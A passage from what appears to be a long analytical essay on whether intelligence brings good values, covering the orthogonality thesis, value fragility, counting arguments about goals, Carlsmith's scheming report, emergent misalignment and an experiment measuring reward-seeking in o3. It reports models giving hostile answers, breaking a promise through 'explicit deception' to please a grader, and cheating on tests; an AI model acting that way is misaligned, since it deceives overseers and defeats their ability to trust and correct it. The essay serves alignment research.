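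Dung sides with Häggström and argues that Müller and Cannon confuse ability with motive. They give good reasons to think that a superintelligence could reconsider its goals, but the orthogonality thesis allows for this and requires only that the machine might not want to. In a short summary of the paper, Dung compares the machine to a footballer who wants his team to win. The footballer has a reason not to let this goal change, because he might then join the other side.

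Yet people do reconsider their deepest aims, and Dung has to explain why a machine would be different. Dung first suggests that our real final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise. This is unconvincing, because it makes a mother's love for her children merely a means of satisfying such drives. Dung also suggests that people and machines may differ because training can set a machine's goals separately from its reasoning.

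It may matter more that people have many conflicting aims, which they cannot state exactly. A man who loves both money and his daughter can use one aim to criticise the other and conclude that he works too much. A machine with similarly muddled aims might also revise them, and Häggström's argument about paperclips would apply to it less neatly. But it would be judging some of its aims by the others, so if none of them concerned people, reflection alone would give it no reason to start caring about us. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage.

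### Railton on moral learning

According to Dung, a successful objection would show that an agent must have certain final goals before it can have, or learn, certain abilities. The philosopher Peter Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, comes closer to showing this than the realists do. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. A mind reaches high general intelligence largely by learning from others and working with them.
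2. To do that, it has to trust others to begin with, understand their aims and give those aims some weight.
3. These capacities are also a large part of moral sensitivity.

Therefore a mind that lost its moral sensitivity would probably lose much of its general intelligence too.

Much of the evidence comes from small children. A baby who waited for proof that adults were reliable would never have the experiences that teach her whom to trust. In their second year, children help strangers finish a task without encouragement or reward. Three- and four-year-olds will resist an adult's rule if they think it harmful or unfair. Two-year-olds are said to be about as good as chimpanzees of the same age at solving problems alone, but the children also work together and share what they gain. Railton thinks this cooperation explains much of people's later lead over chimpanzees.

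Railton also cites research on psychopaths, who have trouble paying attention, controlling their impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. This is weak evidence about machines, because a fault in the brain might cause both the moral and the intellectual problems without either causing the other. Railton concedes that manipulative people can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time by taking advantage of everyone else, but he argues that exploiting a community's knowledge is easier than building such a community. Self-driving cars that shared their data, for example, would learn to drive safely much sooner than cars that each withheld it for strategic advantage.

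Dung again replies that understanding morality differs from caring about it. This doesn't fully answer Railton, who is talking about responding to moral considerations as well as noticing them. A better reply is that an agent can cooperate only because it serves its other goals. Armstrong observes that an AI skilled in cooperation would give it up "if cooperation no longer served its purpose". The machines could also choose whom to cooperate with. A thousand copies of one program might trust one another completely, pool everything they learned and take no interest in people. Railton mentions that children, too, come to favour their own group.

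Railton expects people to be worth more to intelligent machines as partners "than as peons or fodder". That is true only while we can offer the machines something they cannot get more easily elsewhere. The argument is more persuasive as advice to engineers. Railton wants AI systems to learn socially, alongside people, over a long period, and this could well give them better values than they would otherwise have. But it doesn't follow that every highly intelligent system must develop this way.

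### Heylighen and the frame problem

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel makes the stronger claim that intelligence cannot work without values.

1. In the real world, there are far too many possible courses of events for any computer to examine.
2. An intelligent agent must therefore ignore nearly all of them and attend to the few that are relevant.
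3. It needs values to tell it what is relevant.

Therefore an intelligence separated from values could not cope with the real world.

This difficulty is called the frame problem. A chess player has about thirty possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about sixty turns, so there are 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer to a question, with 10,000 words to choose from at each position, has 10<sup>2000</sup> possibilities. Living things manage because evolution has given them many partial values that direct their attention. For example, an animal that bites into a bitter berry spits it out without working through the consequences of eating it.

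A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, is supposed to judge everything only by its effect on the number of paperclips. Heylighen imagines it trying to list every obstacle to making them, including hurricanes, termites, sunspots and nesting birds. It would then have to work out how its remedies affect one another, since replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but introduces the problem of rust. Heylighen concludes that it could never finish, however intelligent it was.

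Chess itself shows why this conclusion is wrong. Programs have beaten the best human players for decades while examining only a tiny fraction of the 10<sup>88</sup> sequences. They estimate how promising each position is, and some have learned to do this by playing against themselves. We could call these estimates values, since they direct the program's search, but they all derive from the single goal of winning. Heylighen allows for something similar when he describes hill-climbing, in which a searcher only has to judge whether the next step leads upwards. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn from experience that power cuts matter and that sunspots rarely do. Like an ordinary paperclip company, it would not have to remove every obstacle.

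The frame problem is therefore a good reason to think that intelligence needs some values, in the thin sense of learned judgements about what is worth attending to, but not that they must be human values. Spiders and octopuses also pick out what is relevant to them without caring about us.

Part of Heylighen's objection still holds. A chess program can learn from millions of games that each end in a clear result, but a system still learning what a factory is would get very little guidance from the number of paperclips it had made. Dung notes that systems trained on a badly chosen score can become extremely skilled at something pointless, such as going round in circles in a video game to collect rewards. But he adds that training fails if rewards are too rare, and he leaves open whether any reward could produce broad ability in the real world. Engineers may have to train a general system on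 many different things, some of which could affect its final goals. That would make a single trivial goal less likely, but we still wouldn't know what goals the system would have instead.

Heylighen also claims that language models absorb human values from human writing and so would never propose feeding people into a paperclip factory. This claim concerns one way of building AI, and only experiments can show how far it is true.

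### Goertzel and goals that keep changing

In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book of that name, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) questions whether final goals are a useful way to describe intelligence. He also gives little weight to what is possible "in principle". He points out that the laws of thermodynamics allow your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken devoted to Chairman Mao, yet nobody worries about it. Bostrom's thesis concerns only what is possible, so its defenders can accept this point.

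Goertzel's alternative is open-ended intelligence, an idea he takes from David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas. An open-ended mind has goals, but it keeps revising them and sometimes drops one it has had for years. Children, for example, get better at pursuing what they wanted as babies, but they also become interested in entirely new things. Goertzel argues that a machine that had to maximise its original goal forever could not develop in this way. Weinbaum told him that competence and goals "co-evolve and co-determine each other". Goertzel also argues from competition. A system that requires its successors to share its goal has fewer designs to choose from than a rival without this requirement, so the rival would probably win.

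This is a fair description of people, and it makes an AI that pursues paperclips forever look less likely. However, goals can change without improving. Goertzel accepts that an AI that starts with human-friendly goals and can freely modify itself will probably abandon them eventually. He even partly agrees that its later goals will have little in common with human values. He differs from Bostrom and Yudkowsky mainly in doubting that this would wipe us out, since such minds might go elsewhere and leave us alone. His argument from competition is not reassuring either, because the winners would be systems that cared only about creating the most powerful successors. Like Railton, he places his hopes in how we build AI, and he recommends making it intrinsically cooperative.

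### Do societies become kinder as they become more capable?

Weinbaum and Veitas attribute open-ended intelligence to societies as well as to individual minds. If moral insight came with intelligence, we might expect to see some sign of it in history.

Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argues that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Most of the outstanding ones in Germany and Austria soon left and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the population. But many of them were Jewish and had lost their posts, so they did not need unusual insight to see what was wrong with the regime. Armstrong gives counterexamples, including Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate in physics who supported Hitler, and Shirō Ishii, the microbiologist who ran Japan's biological weapons experiments on prisoners. These examples all concern individuals, but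 Germany as a whole was one of the most scientifically advanced countries in the world when the Nazis took power.

The abolition of slavery is a more hopeful case. Britain was the first country to industrialise, and in the same period it turned against a trade that had made many of its citizens rich. Hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire, paying slave owners £20 million in compensation. Growing capability probably helped, since cheap printing and better roads made it easier to run a national campaign.

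In the United States, meanwhile, Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 had the opposite effect. It separated cotton fibre from its seeds far faster than people could by hand. Cotton became profitable across much of the South, and planters wanted more slaves to grow it. The country had about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and almost four million in 1860. British mills, then the most advanced in the world, went on buying the cotton long after 1833.

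So the industrial revolution strengthened both the campaign against slavery and the demand for slaves. What happened in each place depended a great deal on who made money from slavery and who had the power to stop it. Governments and corporations are also highly capable and often have aims that differ from ours. Railton argues that people have learned to live with them by developing institutions and norms to counterbalance them, though he calls this "still a work in progress". Even a steady historical trend towards kindness would be weak evidence about machines, because every society so far has consisted of people, most of whom feel something when they see another person suffer.

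## Do most possible goal systems leave out what people value?

If intelligence does not guarantee good values, a self-improving civilisation will have them only if something else instils them. How hard that is depends partly on how complicated those values are. If everything people want could be reduced to one simple thing, such as pleasure, a short instruction might be enough. Several writers on AI argue that human values are complicated, that leaving out a small part can ruin the rest, and that goal systems good for people are therefore very rare among the possible ones.

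### How complicated are human values?

Arbital's *Complexity of value* starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. It tests whether one of these matters only as a means to another by looking for a different way to get the same result. For example, people with a little more freedom are usually a little happier, but we seem to value freedom for itself. A very powerful agent that wanted only happiness would ignore freedom and keep a large number of brains at maximum happiness, and most of us think that something would then be missing.

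The Arbital article measures a task's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would do it. It claims that no short program that directly states a goal would lead even a very capable AI to a good outcome. Learning facts is different, because much of it follows from two short rules, which are to prefer simple hypotheses and to prefer hypotheses that fit the evidence. People evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes, and much the same abilities later let them discover general relativity. According to the article, no similarly short rules underlie values, so an AI that handles a hundred moral problems well might still fail on the next one.

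One argument that most possible goal systems leave out what people value is weak. Most strings of 1,000 bytes can't be compressed much, so, according to Arbital, we should expect attempts to compress human values to fail too. But this is a fact about strings picked at random, and our values came from evolution and culture. The first thousand digits of pi look random, yet a short program can print them. Arbital acknowledges that a tiny program might pick out human values by rerunning evolution billions of times until it found a species like ours, though this would be hopelessly slow and very cruel to the other species.

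Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, test moral theories by imagining a genie that will enforce any set of principles we give it, exactly and forever, throughout the universe. If we tell it to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone, since people who don't exist can't suffer. If we tell it to satisfy human desires, it changes them, because our present desires conflict and simpler ones are easier to satisfy. MIRI's happiness machine rewires brains in a similar way. Muehlhauser and Helm admit that they cannot show that every moral theory would fail, and invite readers to try others.

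They also cite evidence that people don't know their own values well enough to write them down. In one experiment, researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked which was more attractive. They then handed each man the photograph he had chosen, or sometimes secretly the other one, and asked him to explain his choice. Very few of the men noticed the switch, and the rest readily explained why they liked the face they had rejected.

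This is good evidence that we couldn't write our values into a program by hand, but much weaker evidence that a machine couldn't learn them. Nobody can write down adequate rules for recognising a cat in a photograph, but computers have learned to recognise cats from examples. Kaj Sotala's *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015) makes a related criticism. Sotala thinks Muehlhauser and Helm show that an AI could be dangerous just by being indifferent to some of what we care about, but fail to show that it is very difficult to make an AI care.

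Muehlhauser and Helm worry that a machine may learn the wrong lesson from examples. They repeat a story, possibly a legend, about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well until the researchers tested it on new photographs. They had taken all the original pictures of tanks on a sunny day and the pictures without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Whether or not this happened, examples can't teach a machine to distinguish two features that always appear together in them.

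In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), Yudkowsky calls the problem solvable, "but not simply or trivially so", and recommends that machines learn human values in detail. The complexity of value is therefore mainly an argument against relying on a simple written goal.

### A future without boredom

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) also claims that a goal system could include nearly everything we value and still produce a future worth almost nothing. Suppose a powerful mind has all our values except boredom, our dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It would work out the best possible experience and replay it forever, everywhere it could reach.

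Other omissions might be just as bad. A mind that valued the feeling of friendship, but not having real friends, could fill the universe with feelings of friendship that weren't about anyone. A mind that valued discoveries, but not anyone's experience of them, might go on making discoveries after the last conscious being had gone, though Yudkowsky isn't sure that this is possible. He thinks several different omissions would be disastrous, but not that every omission would be.

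A capable mind need not get bored. Boredom pushes people to look for something better, which is often useful, but Yudkowsky argues that looking is useful only up to a point. Imagine spending a year in a town with ten restaurants, caring only about the quality of each dinner. Your best strategy would be to try each restaurant a few times and then go to the best one every night. Most people would get sick of this within months, but an agent without boredom would not. In a discussion of the 2011 paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, a commenter objected that efficient optimisers do exhibit boredom while much remains unexplored. Another asked whether this was like saying that they experience hunger whenever they need to eat to live. This is a good reply because a machine that explores only for the sake of later results will stop when exploring no longer improves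 them.

Whether value is fragile also depends on what is valuable. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters would consider the endlessly repeated experience an excellent future. Yudkowsky also judges the future by how good it could have been. A civilisation might look after everyone on Earth and use the distant galaxies to play one song forever. By his standard it would have wasted nearly everything, yet it would be friendly to humanity. An omission threatens people only if the civilisation's pursuit of its other aims affects something they need.

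### Why strong optimisation makes omissions costly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, such omissions eventually cause arbitrarily large harm. In its model, a person cares about L features of the world, and a state is a list of their values, s = (s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>L</sub>). The person's utility, U(s), increases with each feature. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with each feature. Each feature has a minimum, b<sub>i</sub>.

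The person can change the world only through a robot, which stands for any AI system. The robot maximises a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the person wants. The proxy depends on only J of the L features.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they tell it to maximise only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Each of the four has a numerical value, and the squares of these values cannot add up to more than 100. We can work out what happens if diversity and well-being start high.

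| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the designers benefit, because revenue is low and giving up some diversity to increase it is a good trade. But the system keeps making the same trade after it has become a bad one, and the designers end up worse off than when they started, even though the proxy has improved steadily.

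Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

According to the main theorem, a robot that pushes an incomplete proxy far enough will bring the person's utility down to any given level, however low and whichever features the proxy includes, if two conditions hold. First, for every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that nobody can go on changing the world in one direction forever without making it either impossible or unacceptable. Second, some feature missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough.

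For example, suppose a person cares only about income x and health y, both measured from today's level. Each extra unit of income requires giving up a unit of health, so x + y ≤ 0. Let utility be U = −e<sup>−x</sup> − e<sup>−y</sup>, so each further unit of either is worth less than the one before. Utility today is −2. A robot that maximises income lowers utility to about −3.1 after adding one unit of income and −148 after adding five, and utility can keep falling without limit. If health could not fall by more than one unit, utility would stop falling at about −3.1.

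One reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* thought that the paper's results depended largely on its strong assumptions. In plain words, the main theorem seemed close to a truism to the reviewer: going on forever does unlimited harm unless there is a way to go on forever without doing so.

The assumption that C goes up with every feature is especially important, because it means that a feature missing from the proxy can never help to produce one that the proxy includes. In the real economy it often does. For example, a factory owner who cares only about output still needs workers who are healthy enough to work. The theorem describes a world where people's welfare uses up resources and contributes nothing to production, so it will fit our own world better if the economy comes to need people less.

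The paper also considers remedies. One is for the robot to leave everything outside the proxy exactly as it is. But another reviewer pointed out that if the proxy didn't include a growing tree, the robot would have to keep cutting the tree back to the same height.

A more promising remedy is to keep updating the proxy so that it always includes the features people currently value most relative to the resources they use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to improvement if the robot wastes nothing and does not change the world too fast for people to react. Rapid self-improvement threatens the second condition. The remedy also requires people to know which features matter most, and as the second reviewer noted, someone who knew their whole utility function could just give it to the robot.

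### The counting argument

If values are complex and fragile, goals that are good for people may be rare. The counting argument concludes from this that we are unlikely to get one. A recent post, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, describes its general form, which we can set out like this:

1. A superintelligent AI will have one of a vast number of possible goals.
2. Only a tiny fraction of those goals are compatible with our survival.
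3. There is no good reason to expect the way people build AI to favour that fraction.

Therefore a superintelligent AI will probably have a goal that is incompatible with our survival.

It is hard to say what a "fraction" of possible goals means, because there are infinitely many. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrates the difficulty with a factory about which we know only that it makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If we treat all lengths as equally likely, the probability that the next cube has sides shorter than half a metre is 1/2. If we treat all volumes as equally likely, it is 1/8, because a cube with half-metre sides has an eighth of the maximum volume. To know which answer is right, we would have to find out how the factory makes the cubes.

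Whether most possible goals leave out what people value depends on how we weight them. If we treat a goal as an arbitrary score for every possible state of the world, as some theorems about random utility functions do, hardly any goals have much to do with people. If we give more weight to goals that a short program can state, simple goals dominate, and human welfare is probably not among them. We could also weight goals by how often they appear in human writing, where concern for people is common. The relevant weighting is the one that results from how people build AI, and we can't find it by counting possible goals.

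Suppose people need ten conditions to live, including breathable air, fresh water and a bearable temperature, and will die if any of them fails. If a goal system secures each condition independently with probability 1/2, all ten hold in only one case in 1,024. If the probability is 0.9, all ten hold in about 35% of cases, and if it is 0.99, they hold in about 90%. Whether the example supports despair or cautious optimism therefore depends on the probability of securing each condition, which nobody has measured.

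The assumption of independence matters just as much. Suppose half of all goal systems include enough concern for people to secure all ten conditions, and the other half secure none. Each condition still holds half the time, but so do all ten together. A machine with the goal of keeping people alive doesn't need a separate goal for each condition, because it can work out that people need air and water. Independence is more plausible for a machine with no concern for people, which would leave the air breathable only by luck.

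In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares such reasoning to a common argument for creationism. Creationists count the possible proteins, point out that hardly any work, and conclude that life could not have found the working ones by chance. But evolution did not pick whole proteins at random, and developers don't pick goals at random either. The comparison is a fair criticism of the third premise, but it doesn't show that developers' methods find safe goals as well as evolution found useful proteins.

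### Carlsmith on scheming, and Belrose and Pope's parody

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses a more specific counting argument. It examines whether an AI might behave well in training only to gain power later, which Carlsmith calls scheming. An AI that behaves well because it wants what its trainers want must have a fairly specific goal, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. Whether it wants paperclips or more sand to count, its best plan may be to please its trainers until it is free to act. So more goals would make an AI scheme than would make it sincerely well behaved, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

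Carlsmith prefers a vaguer version of the argument. He argues that a model could seemingly become a schemer in many ways, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some reason to think that training will avoid them. He concedes that this is "not especially principled", and that training might quickly overcome the large number of possible schemers if it actively selected against them. Goals that lead to scheming seem "scarily common" to him, but the idea that a real model is doing well because it is plotting also seems very specific. Weighing these impressions, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25%, assuming that the AI has goals and understands its situation.

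Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 with *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They argue that the same reasoning would imply, falsely, that neural networks can only memorise. A network that has learned to add must get every sum right, while one that has memorised its training examples can give any answers to the rest. There are far more ways to memorise than to learn addition, so by this reasoning training should produce a network that memorises.

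Researchers trained a network on 992 sums, and it learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so there are about 10<sup>430,100,828</sup> ways to assign an answer to every pair. The network learned to add even though, of all the assignments that get those 992 sums right, the proportion that also get at least half of the others right is too small for standard software to compute.

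This happens even though bad networks are possible. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. These networks were often close to the one that ordinary training found, which was 98.5% accurate on new examples.

Belrose and Pope think both arguments wrongly assume that we should give every possible outcome the same probability when we know of no reason to favour any. Applied carelessly, this rule gives everything a 50% chance, since either it happens or it doesn't. They also doubt that an AI has a definite goal inside it for us to count. In their view it learns many habits, and we may describe some of its behaviour as the pursuit of a goal. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether a frog is trying to catch flies or small black dots, because evolution only had to produce frogs that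 behaved well in the situations they were likely to meet.

This seems right for a frog in its pond, but a frog in a laboratory will also snap at small dark pellets, and there the difference affects whether it eats. A rapidly improving civilisation would likewise keep putting its machines into situations that nobody had trained them for.

Belrose and Pope also give the example of a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and chooses the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They argue that the system would not start blackmailing the hospital's managers, however many plans it considered. It would be more likely to pick a silly plan that happened to score well, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. This is somewhat reassuring about scheming, but the system would still fail to produce a usable plan for the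 operation.

### The replies to Belrose and Pope

Some of those who replied accept that we can't count all functions equally. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, points out that simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters, so they should get more weight. Adding correctly is a much simpler rule than getting 992 sums right and giving arbitrary answers to the rest. With this weighting, the counting argument correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. But it still suggests that an AI is unlikely to end up with human values, because they are complicated and there are many simpler things for an AI to want.

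A critic in the same discussion asked what counting possible goal systems adds once we weight them by simplicity. Suppose a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the probability of heads is close to 0.6, because the tosses have ruled out guesses far from it. Training data can narrow down complicated rules in the same way. For example, chatbots taught to follow instructions with English examples also follow them in many other languages.

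A better reply from defenders of the counting argument is that training may not rule out bad goals the way it rules out bad arithmetic. A network with the wrong rule for addition gives wrong answers, and training corrects it. But an AI that wanted the wrong thing could give all the right answers if it understood that it was in training, so its good behaviour would be poor evidence of a good goal. The commenter who made this point accepted that it applies only to systems capable of long-term deception, and that without such systems counting would be negligible evidence. Deception also takes extra computation, because the AI has to keep track of both the truth and its false story, which gives honesty some advantage.

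So Belrose and Pope have refuted the simple counting argument, but a good record in training is less reassuring for a very capable AI than for an adding network. They also estimate that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. This doesn't follow from the refutation, which leaves scheming as likely as it would have been without the counting argument. They briefly give other reasons to think scheming is unlikely. For instance, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. But such a low estimate needs stronger support.

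Pessimists also bear the burden of proof. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for offering no testable theory to support their prediction that current training methods will give AIs alien preferences. Experiments on trained models are better evidence about the preferences training produces than any count of possible goals.

### How much concern is enough?

Developers build systems that they know how to build and that somebody wants, so the goals of real systems will probably be mostly achievable and economically useful ones. Many people would pay for a machine that makes money or does what its customers ask, but hardly anyone would pay for a superintelligence that counts grains of sand. This makes the more exotic goals unlikely, at least as deliberate choices, and gives us strong reason to reject any argument that treats all possible goals as equally likely.

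However, a useful goal may still leave out a great deal. A government trying to maximise national income could persuade every parent to pay a neighbour to look after their children, and to look after the neighbour's children for the same fee. Measured income would rise even though no child received more care. Goals like this are useful and easy to measure, which makes them good examples of the incomplete proxies in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

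A more hopeful reply is that a goal system does not have to match human values perfectly, because a machine that cared only a little about people could still treat them well. The Earth receives about half a billionth of the sun's light. Suppose a machine could use all the sun's energy for a project of its own, and cared about our having good lives a millionth as much as it cared about the whole project. Leaving us our sunlight would shrink the project by half a billionth, so the machine would gain about two thousand times more than it lost.

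In the ten-conditions example, a little concern of this kind would secure all ten at once, but only if it were concern for the right thing. A machine with a slight preference for keeping humans alive might store us unconscious in a warehouse, since that would take even less energy. One that cared slightly about whether we got what we chose would be much safer, provided it didn't find it easier to change our choices.

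## What goals do trained AI systems end up with?

How likely an AI is to end up with a bad goal depends on how people build it, and there is now evidence about this from real systems. The most capable ones are language models, which are neural networks that produce text and can use it to operate other software. Developers train a language model in stages rather than writing a goal into it, and each stage favours something slightly different.

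### From prediction to reinforcement

In the first stage of training, a network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. Beam, a model from the company Reflection AI, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A network has to learn something about grief and tact to predict how a letter of condolence continues, and something about deceit to predict how a fraudster's email does. At this stage a model can imitate almost anyone. Heylighen is right that models absorb human values from human writing, but they also absorb human vices.

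Developers then train the model towards one character. They describe the assistant they want, perhaps as honest and considerate, and train the model on conversations that fit the description. Often people also compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the model learns to give answers that this network scores highly. Of the training stages, this one pushes the model most directly towards human values. But the score measures what people approve of when they read an answer, and people may prefer a flattering answer to a true one.

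The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks such as fixing a fault in a program. The model makes many attempts, an automatic grader scores them, and training makes whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) puts the number of practice environments at about a million and says that RL now uses more computing power, on balance, than the original prediction stage. Beam made over 100 million attempts in four weeks. A grader can easily check whether a program passes its tests, but not whether the customer would be happy with how the model made it pass, so this stage pushes the model towards proxies for what the customer wants.

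Training on a proxy can favour a worse system even when nobody is cheating. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) discusses a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. One version predicts ordinary driving slightly better than another, but in a rare emergency it gives equal probability to hitting an obstacle and going round it. Suppose emergencies make up one moment in 100,000. Under the usual scoring rule, giving the right manoeuvre a probability of one half incurs a penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69, which adds about 0.000007 to the average. Almost any improvement on ordinary roads outweighs that, so the more dangerous version gets the better score.

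Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps between a proxy and the real aim. For example, a model might write a program that passes every test its developers supply but fails on an input they never tried. In mathematics, a sound proof checker can close the gap because it accepts only valid proofs, but nobody has a comparable checker for whether something is good for people.

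### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of bad training can change a model's behaviour very broadly. They took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that already behaved well, and trained it on 6,000 further examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. Then they asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, the model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original model almost never did this. They called the effect emergent misalignment. In a later version, published in *Nature* in 2026, they reported rates as high as 50%.

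In one comparison, the users in the examples explained that they needed insecure code for a class on computer security. The model learned to write the same flawed code but still behaved well elsewhere. The model's behaviour elsewhere therefore seems to depend on what the examples imply about the person writing the code. Someone who secretly gives a customer dangerous software is probably untrustworthy in other ways, and a model that can imitate almost anyone can fit the examples by becoming more like that person.

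Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage is broad but uneven, with much worse answers to some questions than to others. They varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better in general, and found no strong example. The network's internal activity while reading a question, measured before the narrow training began, also partly predicted how well the model would answer it afterwards. Earlier training had therefore partly determined where the bad behaviour would appear.

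In the simplest versions of the counting argument, an AI's goals have an independent chance of covering each thing people need. These experiments suggest that a model's dispositions are linked, because it learned from text written by people whose traits go together. Teaching a model one habit, good or bad, may therefore give it others of the same kind.

### Do models have values, or only opinions?

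A language model might write that AIs should enslave people without having a lasting preference on the matter. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked whether language models only repeat opinions or have values that fit together. They studied models' choices between outcomes and looked for a single scale, or utility function, that would account for them. Suppose a model chooses a new hospital over a new school, the school over a new stadium, and the stadium over the hospital. No scale can account for these choices, because they form a circle. A model that answered at random would produce such a circle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular.

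Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences became more coherent as the models became more capable. Developers probably wouldn't have chosen some of these preferences, such as models valuing themselves above people in some cases.

This is some evidence against Belrose and Pope's suggestion that an AI may have no definite goal. But a model that has to choose between two outcomes will give an answer even if it has no preference, and a more capable model may just be better at giving consistent answers. Consistent answers to a questionnaire also don't show that the model would act on them. A better test is to give a model a reason to act differently and see what it does.

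### Pleasing the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) carried out such a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to measure reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do whatever it believes its grader will reward. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that shares their intentions.

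The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research (an organisation that studies deceptive AI), made the two motives conflict by changing the model's beliefs. They generated thousands of fake memos, news articles and other documents about a world in which OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in code and its leadership prefers double ones. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy then uses the marks it believes the grader prefers, the model is reward-seeking. Both kinds of quotation mark work equally well in code, so the model had no other reason to switch.

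They tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but often failed with a model trained to please users. They then applied it to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a single RL run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later snapshots sided more strongly with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership. The results changed much less between snapshots when the conflict was between users and the leadership, so the model had not simply become more responsive to what it read about anyone's wishes.

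They also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, but breaking the promise is the way to get the job done. This is how often it broke its promise:

| Snapshot of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents given to the model also stated that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a clear example, the late snapshot described its plan as "explicit deception" and went ahead with it.

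The late snapshot kept its promises more often than the early one when it thought honesty would be rewarded, but its honesty had also come to depend much more on what it believed about the grader. A company that looked only at the last column would miss this dependence and conclude that training had made the model more honest. We can't tell from such a model's good record what it would do if nobody were grading it or if the grader made mistakes.

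This evidence is limited because the tasks were nearly all about coding, and on some sets of tasks the rise in reward-seeking was small or uncertain. The snapshots also hadn't been through the safety training that developers normally give a model before release. Højmark and colleagues doubt that such training will be enough, because a model that correctly guesses what the safety graders want will score well without changing its aim. Their worry is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it.

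Højmark and colleagues also compared ordinary models with versions that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, switching the model's beliefs about the grader changed its coding style by an average of 33 percentage points before it was trained to cheat and 86 points afterwards. In another model, Kimi K2.5, the figure rose from 2 points to 15. They cite other work in which learning to cheat also made models behave worse in unrelated situations. This looks like emergent misalignment, and developers could easily cause it by mistake, because a carelessly designed grader rewards cheating. Telling the model during training that the cheating is allowed helps somewhat, much as mentioning a security class did in Betley's experiment.

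### Why some traits spread

Reward-seeking becomes more common in RL even though nobody sets out to reward it. To help analyse this, Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It describes mathematically which pressures in RL make a trait more or less common, and they checked it against real training runs.

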